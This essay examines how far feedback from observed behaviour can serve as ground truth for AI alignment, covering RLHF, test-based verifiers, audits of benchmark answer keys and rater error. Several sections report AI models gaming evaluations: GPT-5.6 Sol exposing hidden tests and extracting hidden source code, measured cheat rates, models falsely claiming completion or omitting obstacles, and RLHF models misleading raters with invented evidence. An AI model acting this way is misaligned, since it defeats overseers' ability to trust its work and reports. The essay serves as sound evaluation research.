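# Ground truth for AI alignment: what feedback from observed behaviour can and cannot establish

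## How observed behaviour becomes training and test data

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build them intend. An obvious way to do this is to give a system a task and judge whether it did what its developers wanted. The verdict can serve as a reward during training, which makes the system more likely to repeat the behaviour. It can also count towards a score that helps the developers decide whether to release the system.

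Much of engineering relies on testing products and correcting the faults that appear. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Cold Takes, uses car safety as an example. Manufacturers crash test cars and test-drive them where there is little traffic. The results give a fair indication of what will happen on ordinary roads, and a fault that slips through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. If AI safety worked the same way, a developer could test a system, change the training method after a bad result and feel fairly secure after a good one. The essay argues that a good result may mislead, for instance because a system that behaves well and one that has become good at hiding bad behaviour can produce the same test results. Whether this approach works therefore depends on how often the test verdicts are wrong, and in which cases.

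### Ground truth, labels and rewards

Verdicts that developers can rely on are usually called ground truth. The term comes from remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for measurements made on the ground rather than read from an image taken far above. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace this history and observe that the term is used more loosely in machine learning, for datasets that people regard as holding the true values. In this sense, ground truth is data that developers take as correct and use to train a system or score its outputs.

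Data treated as correct may be wrong, and several different datasets may have a claim to be the correct one. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into five coarser classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart. In a widely used dataset of mushrooms, the compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That rule is sensible for people gathering mushrooms to eat, but the dataset no longer shows which of its "poisonous" mushrooms were known to be poisonous.

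*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses "ground truth" more strictly, to mean the true value of whatever a label is meant to measure. It treats labelling as a kind of measurement, which can be assessed for reliability (whether it gives the same result twice) and validity (whether the result is correct). Annotation teams mostly check whether several annotators agree, but agreement is evidence only of reliability, since annotators may all misread the instructions in the same way.

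The term "ground truth" can refer to either the true value of a behaviour, V, or a judgement of it, J. V is how good the behaviour actually is by the standard the developers intend, whether or not anyone can see it. J is the score or label that an overseer gives after seeing part of what happened. The overseer may be a person, a program or another AI model. Developers who treat J as ground truth are assuming that it is close enough to V for their purpose.

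A label is a judgement attached to a single item, such as "this code contains a fault" or "the first answer is better than the second". A reward is a number that training is designed to increase. The training set contains the examples the system learns from, and the test set contains examples that developers keep separate to estimate how well it has learned.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known method of using human judgements to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

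Developers start with a language model that can only continue a piece of text, and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions itself. Next, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would like a given answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model makes this practical because it can score far more answers than any team of people could read.

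V never enters this process. The language model learns from a prediction of J, and J comes from particular people. Högberg and colleagues quote the InstructGPT team's warning that its 40 contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual model, which assumes that each person has desires that fit some reward function and treats the reward model as an approximation of that person's evaluations. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimise it.

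RLHF is now one stage in a longer training sequence. Another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Humans no longer rate the outputs, but there is still an overseer, because someone has to decide what the program checks.

### From behaviour to learned objective

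Several steps separate what a system does from what it learns from feedback, and an error can enter at each. Suppose a company's payroll program underpays night staff because it loses some of the hours when a shift runs past midnight. The company assigns the repair to an AI agent, a model that can read files, edit code and run commands. Automated tests and a human reviewer then check the repair. The tests follow the format Epoch AI describes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, while others already passed and must still pass.

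The agent's edits are its behaviour, and the outcome in the world is what the program then pays people. The overseers see only the test results, the changed lines and the agent's summary of its work. From these they form J, a verdict such as pass or fail, or accept or refuse. If the agent's developers use J as a reward, the agent's learned objective is whatever training has led it to favour. V here is how well the repair makes the program pay everyone correctly, now and later, without damaging anything else.

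An outcome doesn't always show whether the behaviour behind it was good, because it also depends on circumstances. Suppose the repair works on ordinary nights but leaves workers underpaid by an hour on the night the clocks go back. Anyone who checks the payslips in June will find no errors. A good repair could also look bad if a bank transfer happened to fail at the same time.

Overseers may miss harm even after it has happened. For example, one small depot might record its shifts in a different format, so that its staff still lose their hours. No test covers the depot, and the reviewer doesn't check payslips, only code. Here the overseers miss the harm by accident. MIRI, a research institute, has published the stronger claim that no human-generated reward signal is a reliable ground truth about alignment, because an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving the people who give it.

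Reviewers can also misjudge what they see. A reviewer may have everything needed to spot a faulty line on the screen and still approve it, because the summary sounds confident and the change looks like many others that were fine. Showing this reviewer more of the program would not obviously help.

The last step can fail even when every judgement is right. If every repair that passed during training also paid people correctly, then "pay people correctly" and "make the checks pass" would have earned exactly the same rewards, and the rewards cannot show which of the two the agent has learned to favour. More generally, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that feedback pushes models towards outputs that seem more helpful, which mostly improves them but risks teaching them to optimise for the wrong thing. The form of the feedback can also limit training. According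 to *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), training can fail to reach a nearly optimal solution even with an infinite supply of error-free rankings, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measures how far apart two reasonable overseers can be on repairs much like this one. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models (the newest model dated from 2025) without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. They rejected some patches over style and project standards, and others for the more serious reason that the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem.

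Even an experienced maintainer's acceptance is a noisy measurement of V. METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68% of them. Part of that gap may come from the setting, since the issues were old and the reviewers had to work without their usual automated tools. METR attributes some of it to subjectivity over the last details of a patch. The AI models had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so we cannot tell from the refusals what they could manage with feedback. The experiment does establish that a pass from the tests and a maintainer's acceptance are different judgements.

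### Changing a system and deciding whether to trust it

Developers use judgements of a system's behaviour both to change the system and to decide whether to trust it. An error that does little harm in one use can be serious in the other.

Suppose the reviewer presses the wrong button on one repair in ten, at random. Random errors average out over thousands of training examples, so good repairs still receive more reward than bad ones, and the main drawback is that training needs more data. But if the company relies on one reviewer's verdict to decide whether the agent can edit the live payroll without review, there are no other judgements to offset a mistake.

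The untested depot, by contrast, causes a systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of case however many judgements the company collects. The gap is a modest risk when an ordinary programmer writes a repair without studying the tests, because such a repair has no particular reason to go wrong at that depot. The risk is greater when an agent is trained against the tests, because training then selects behaviours by their score, which is known as optimisation pressure. If a shortcut that neglects the depot is easier to find than a full repair, training is likely to find the shortcut.

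*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of this. Developers have a list of training methods, only one in ten of which produces an aligned system, and a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who tries one method after another until a trained system passes will therefore end up with an aligned system half the time. Since 180 systems in 1,000 pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

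If the developer instead uses the same test in training, penalising systems that fail it, the chance of an aligned result probably stays near the original 10%. The example assumes that the test is easy to get round, because every misaligned system that fails is close to another misaligned system that passes, and training only has to make the small step between them. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the arithmetic, the 10% is an informed guess about how training would behave. The post compares the two uses of the test to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The question works well when it takes people by surprise, but badly if a poster has already announced the sentence and a prize of a million pounds, because anyone can look up the translation.

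Holding the test back helps much less under worse assumptions. If one method in a hundred works, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. The methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying the next one achieves little. And developers seldom choose methods at random. They look at earlier scores when choosing the next one, which brings back some optimisation pressure. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has a separate category for data used in this way, validation data, which are used to tune the learning process. Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data are used for an independent evaluation.

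*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to separating training signals too sharply from test signals. Ordinary training objectives already contain many signals somewhat related to alignment, so no developer can keep all of them out of training. Developers must instead choose which ones to reserve for testing, and that choice determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

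### Whether there is a truth to observe

It is unclear whether observation can yield judgements close enough to V for training or testing, and how anyone could find out. Measuring the error in J seems to require comparing J with V, but as Harvey and colleagues remark, anyone who already had the ground truth for every item would not need annotation.

Some writers on alignment reject the premise, shared by both questions, that human values have a ground truth. They argue that what people rightly value changes over time and with small details of a situation. For example, a promise to keep a secret binds until someone's safety depends on breaking it, and no list of rules or fitted reward function is likely to cover every such exception. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related complaint that current training on preferences treats them as fixed and the same for everyone,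 and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against taking preferences as the basic material of alignment. The objection to a ground truth is stronger for some tasks than for others. Employment contracts and tax law mostly determine what a correct payslip is, so a repair to the payroll program has a V even if human values in general do not. If the company asked the same agent whether to abolish the night shift, there might be no settled standard for its answer, and then an overseer's judgement of it could not be correct or mistaken in the same sense.

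## Tasks whose results can be checked

Some tasks have a standard settled enough for a program to apply without help. The main examples are games, formal proofs and programs with tests, and they are the best case for treating observed results as ground truth.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

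### Games, proofs and programs

The rules of chess define checkmate completely, so a program can determine from the final position who won. If developers want a system that wins at chess, the verdict J equals the true value V in every game. J would match V less closely if they wanted a patient opponent for beginners, because the result of a game doesn't show whether the beginner learned anything.

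Mathematicians can get similar certainty from a formal proof, which they write in a programming language such as Lean. A checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Epoch AI proposes Lean for a set of 68 problems because checking proofs in ordinary prose takes experts a lot of work. Someone still has to check that the Lean version of each problem matches what the mathematicians meant. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch AI directed an AI system to translate the other 18 and warns that these may still contain errors. Such errors are easy to make. For example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 in Lean if the author declares the numbers as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A statement that overlooks this may be far easier to prove than the intended conjecture.

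A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, which may be a tiny sample, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. For example, a payroll program's test suite might contain fifty combinations of shift start and end times. There are about two million possible combinations, because a shift can start at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day and end at any other, and dates, breaks and contracts add more.

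### How a verifier turns a result into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on checks of this kind. The program that runs the check is the verifier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how that benchmark scores a repair, and developers can produce a reward in the same way:

1. The developers give the model a description of the fault and a copy of the code from before the repair. They keep the tests hidden.
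2. The model writes a change to the code.
3. The verifier applies the change, then runs the tests for the repair and the tests for everything that worked before.
4. If every test passes, the verifier returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

In training, a model usually makes several attempts at each task. Suppose the model attempts the payroll repair eight times and two attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The learning algorithm then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

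The algorithm receives only the ones and zeros. A careful repair and a poor one that slips past the tests both count as +0.75.

A developer can trust such a reward only if the specification is complete, meaning that everything the developer cares about affects the verdict. The rules of chess meet this condition, but a test suite rarely does.

Checking must also be quick, because every attempt made in training has to be checked. Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the scoring program allows that function 30 seconds to run. The check is this quick because it covers only the final answer, not the reasoning.

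The system must also be unable to alter the check or read the answers. A chess program cannot change the rules of the game, but an agent with broad access to a computer may be able to edit the tests or find the expected results in a file.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the payroll repair passes every test. The company now knows that the program gives the expected result for the shifts in the tests. It still does not know:

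- whether staff whose shifts appear in no test get the right pay, such as those at the small depot or anyone working when the clocks go back;
- whether the agent wrote a general repair or just stored the expected results for the tested shifts;
- whether those expected results are right, since the programmer who wrote the tests may have misread the rule on unpaid breaks;
- whether other calculations that use the same hours, such as overtime and pension contributions, still work;
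- whether the program can process the whole staff in time for payday;
- whether anyone will repay the money that staff lost in earlier months;
- whether the agent did anything else along the way, such as copying personal records to another machine.

The company could write tests for several of these once someone had thought of them, and each test would make the specification a little more complete. But an added test may also require something that no reasonable engineer would consider part of the task.

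### Errors in answer keys

A benchmark's answer key is the set of tests or solutions it treats as correct. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found serious faults in a large share of the problems they examined.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts screen each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

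OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

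The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark of 500, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not select may contain more errors. Selecting problems this way is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since models can pass those. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, which suggests that overly lenient tests are common too.

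OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so any faults there would add to the total.

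This audit found lenient tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents put the share at 4.1%. The two reviews differed more on this category than on any other.

In hindsight, the top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, was a sign that something was wrong with the benchmark. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, only 66% to 73% were sound, so a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain part of this, and so could copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

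Mathematics has clearer answers than software, but FrontierMath's answer key was no better, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By the time the corrected version came out in June, the share found to have errors had risen to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

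Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing firm's blog, reports that the correction generally raised scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the old answer key was still fairly reliable for comparing models, but not for estimating how many problems each could solve. The same errors would do more harm in training, because the model would be rewarded for wrong answers.

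### How the auditors found the faults

OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by investigating a strong model's failures. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. A faulty answer key is a more likely explanation when a model that solves most problems keeps failing the same one than when a weak model fails, because the weak model would probably have failed anyway.

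Some successes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, so they must have seen some of the benchmark in training. This is known as contamination. It inflates scores and can also hide a faulty test, because a model that remembers the expected answer can pass a test that a sound solution would fail.

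Models' failed attempts also helped the filter flag tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI attributes the FrontierMath corrections to its AI-assisted review and does not mention failures by particular models. In both cases, AI systems flagged suspect items and people then examined them. This works well when a fault is easy to recognise once flagged. It works less well when the AI system and whoever wrote the answer key make the same mistake, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to check the item.

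### Deciding what counts as success

Even when the answer key is correct, people can disagree about whether a model has done the task. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models gave valid answers to two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who noted that both solutions used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. These solutions are successes for anyone who just wants the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the models can do the mathematics the problems were meant to require.

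A disagreement of this kind can change a result by a factor of more than twenty. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model itself can keep running.

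In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

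| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success overrates the model for any job that lacks the loophole. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three figures also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success in each.

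METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Running the tests more times might have narrowed the intervals, but could not have shown which row to use, because someone has to decide what counts as success before a time horizon can be measured.

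### How often models cheat

Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, cite two figures that developers published for coding tasks that no honest attempt can pass. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These are different kinds of misbehaviour, so the figures do not show which model is more honest. Both rates would probably be lower on ordinary work, since Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

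Developers may set impossible tasks by accident. If a training task's tests reject every correct solution, all honest attempts receive 0. Only attempts that get around the tests or happen to match the faulty answer key can receive 1, and training makes these attempts more likely. Such a key is therefore worse than one with random errors, which would reward good and bad attempts alike.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built a benchmark called CheatBench after its researchers noticed agents taking shortcuts on freelance jobs, such as faking a 3D rendering with an image generator. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports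 a rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which is still unfinished. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to what it will do on others.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. In one environment, Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

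False reports can make cheating hard to count. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Reports can also mislead by omission. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In the payroll example, such an omission might keep the reviewer from checking the depot.

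### Work that no program can check

Much of the work people want from AI systems has no verifier. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the results, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, makes this point about Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November 2026 update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

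*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar gap at Epoch AI. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, even though two of them lead its general capabilities index. Models are, however, getting better at less tidy work. IT Brew reports that the best ones now do a passable job on about a fifth of the freelance tasks in another Center for AI Safety benchmark, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

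These results do not show exactly how much weaker the models are at work that no program can check, because the overseer changes along with the task. A program decides whether code passes its tests, while METR's own employees decided whether an evaluation was useful. The models may have done worse, or the employees may have applied a stricter standard than a test suite does. To distinguish between these explanations, METR would need to know how accurate its employees' judgements are.

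## Errors in human judgement

The accuracy of a group of raters, the people who judge a system's outputs, depends on how often each rater is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same things. Suppose five raters judge whether the payroll repair is sound, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three raters are wrong. The chance of exactly three wrong verdicts is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Four wrong verdicts add 0.6% and five add 0.03%, so the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

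Now suppose that none of the raters has heard of the small depot, and one repair in ten has a flaw that affects only the depot. Every rater approves these repairs, so the majority is wrong about all of them, and adding raters cannot bring the error below 10%.

The two groups can be hard to tell apart. If the raters with the blind spot are more careful elsewhere, and make independent mistakes on only one in nine of the other repairs, then each of them is also wrong 20% of the time overall:

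| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each rater | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate of a majority of five | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Error rate of a majority of eleven | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| How often two raters agree | 68% | 82% |

Members of the less accurate group agree with each other more often because they make the same mistakes. A company that used agreement to choose between the two groups would therefore choose the less accurate one.

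### Training on noisy labels

Random labelling errors average out in training because they pull the model in different directions, while correct labels pull it in the same direction.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much label error a network can tolerate in its training data. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and added as many as 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. With 100 added, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. The best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

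The network needed more clean labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Training worked under these conditions because the correct label was still the most common one. With twenty random labels for every clean one, each image has on average three correct labels and two for each wrong digit. The wrong labels, about 86% of the total, are spread over nine digits. Rolnick and colleagues then concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, such as those a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy changed little until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct label, and then it fell.

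Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks can tolerate errors that are equally likely to land on any wrong label. With K possible labels and enough data, these networks approach the best achievable accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. The limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% when a rater chooses between two answers, as people usually do in RLHF. It is also 50% for ten digits if every mistake about a given digit produces the same wrong label.

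Neither result covers mistakes that depend on the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend on which digit an image showed, but not on how the image looked. Suppose 2% of the images are sevens with a bar through them, and raters always label these as fours but label every other image correctly. The labels are then 98% correct, far cleaner than any in the experiment, but a network that learns them well will also call barred sevens fours. If the same raters label the test set, the network will score 100% despite this error. Rolnick and colleagues accept that experts still need to vet the test set.

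### Yudkowsky's argument and the noisy-label reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that human ratings contain many mistakes like the one about barred sevens. The argument is point 20 in a list, published by MIRI, of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If people reliably give high ratings to wrong answers that sound confident, a model trained to predict their ratings must score those answers highly too, because scoring only correctness would make its predictions less accurate. With more ratings, the model also predicts the raters' mistakes more accurately. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

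Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* contains a well-known reply to the argument about systematic error. In it, Doomimir defends a view close to Yudkowsky's. Simplicia cites the network that learned MNIST from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small drop in performance rather than a catastrophe. She finds the argument plausible as philosophy and admits that the experiment might not apply to future AI. Doomimir never answers her question directly, but a reader's comment below the dialogue offers point 20 as the standard answer.

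The two arguments assume different kinds of error. The MNIST experiment assumes that the correct label is the most common one for every digit, while Yudkowsky assumes that most raters are wrong about some kinds of case. Both kinds of error can occur in the same data. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 950 pairs, they choose the better answer 80% of the time. In the other 50, the worse answer sounds more confident, and they choose it 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 77.5%.

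A model that learned which answer most raters prefer in each kind of case would be right about the 950 pairs and wrong about the 50. Its accuracy would be 95%, much higher than that of the raters who trained it, which supports Simplicia's view. But training would remove only the raters' random errors. On the 50 pairs, where a systematic error led the raters to choose the worse answer 70% of the time, the model would choose it every time.

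The harm this does depends on how often the 50 cases come up. If they remain 5% of the model's work, Simplicia's "small performance reduction" is a fair description. They may become much more common if a reward model's mistakes determine which answers the system learns to give. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires a system powerful enough to act on the error at scale, which no experiment with raters can establish.

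A commenter on the dialogue adds a distinction from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. A network that labels videos could learn to recognise what they show, or it could learn to predict what a person would say they show. The two networks would differ on a video that shows a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels the video an apple. The commenter suggests that whether training produces the first or the second is a complicated empirical question, which reasoning about a perfect learner cannot settle.

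### Raters under time pressure

Researchers can measure how often raters make the same mistake by checking their judgements against a held-back answer, a correct one that the experimenter knows but the raters don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to compare people's judgements of a model before and after RLHF. Their models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old, but the experiment is still one of the most detailed of its kind.

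In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The held-back answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the second task, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write their own tests. The held-back verdict came from an average of 34 tests per program. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

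Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model based either on general preferences between chatbot answers or on judgements of this particular task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that the students relied on a few simple tests of their own. After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although these were hardly more correct.

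| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Someone who ignored the passage and tossed a coin would be wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of 58.5% suggests that the arguments misled people. Taking a majority vote among more raters would make this worse. If each of five raters were independently wrong 58.5% of the time on every question, the majority would be wrong about 66% of the time.

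The programming results also suggest that raters shared mistakes. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth but 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been independent, two raters would have had only the truth in common, and the correlation between them would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something else, such as trying the same simple tests.

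Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on programs written after RLHF, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds versus 540) and tried slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the student's first test. The RLHF model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. In the question-answering task, raters found its invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

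Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models answered correctly more often and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### A dispute over the training setup

In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that ordinary RLHF would not have produced the models in the original paper. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check by GPT-4o. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the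 same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original training. When they restored the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The newer model or the written reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference.

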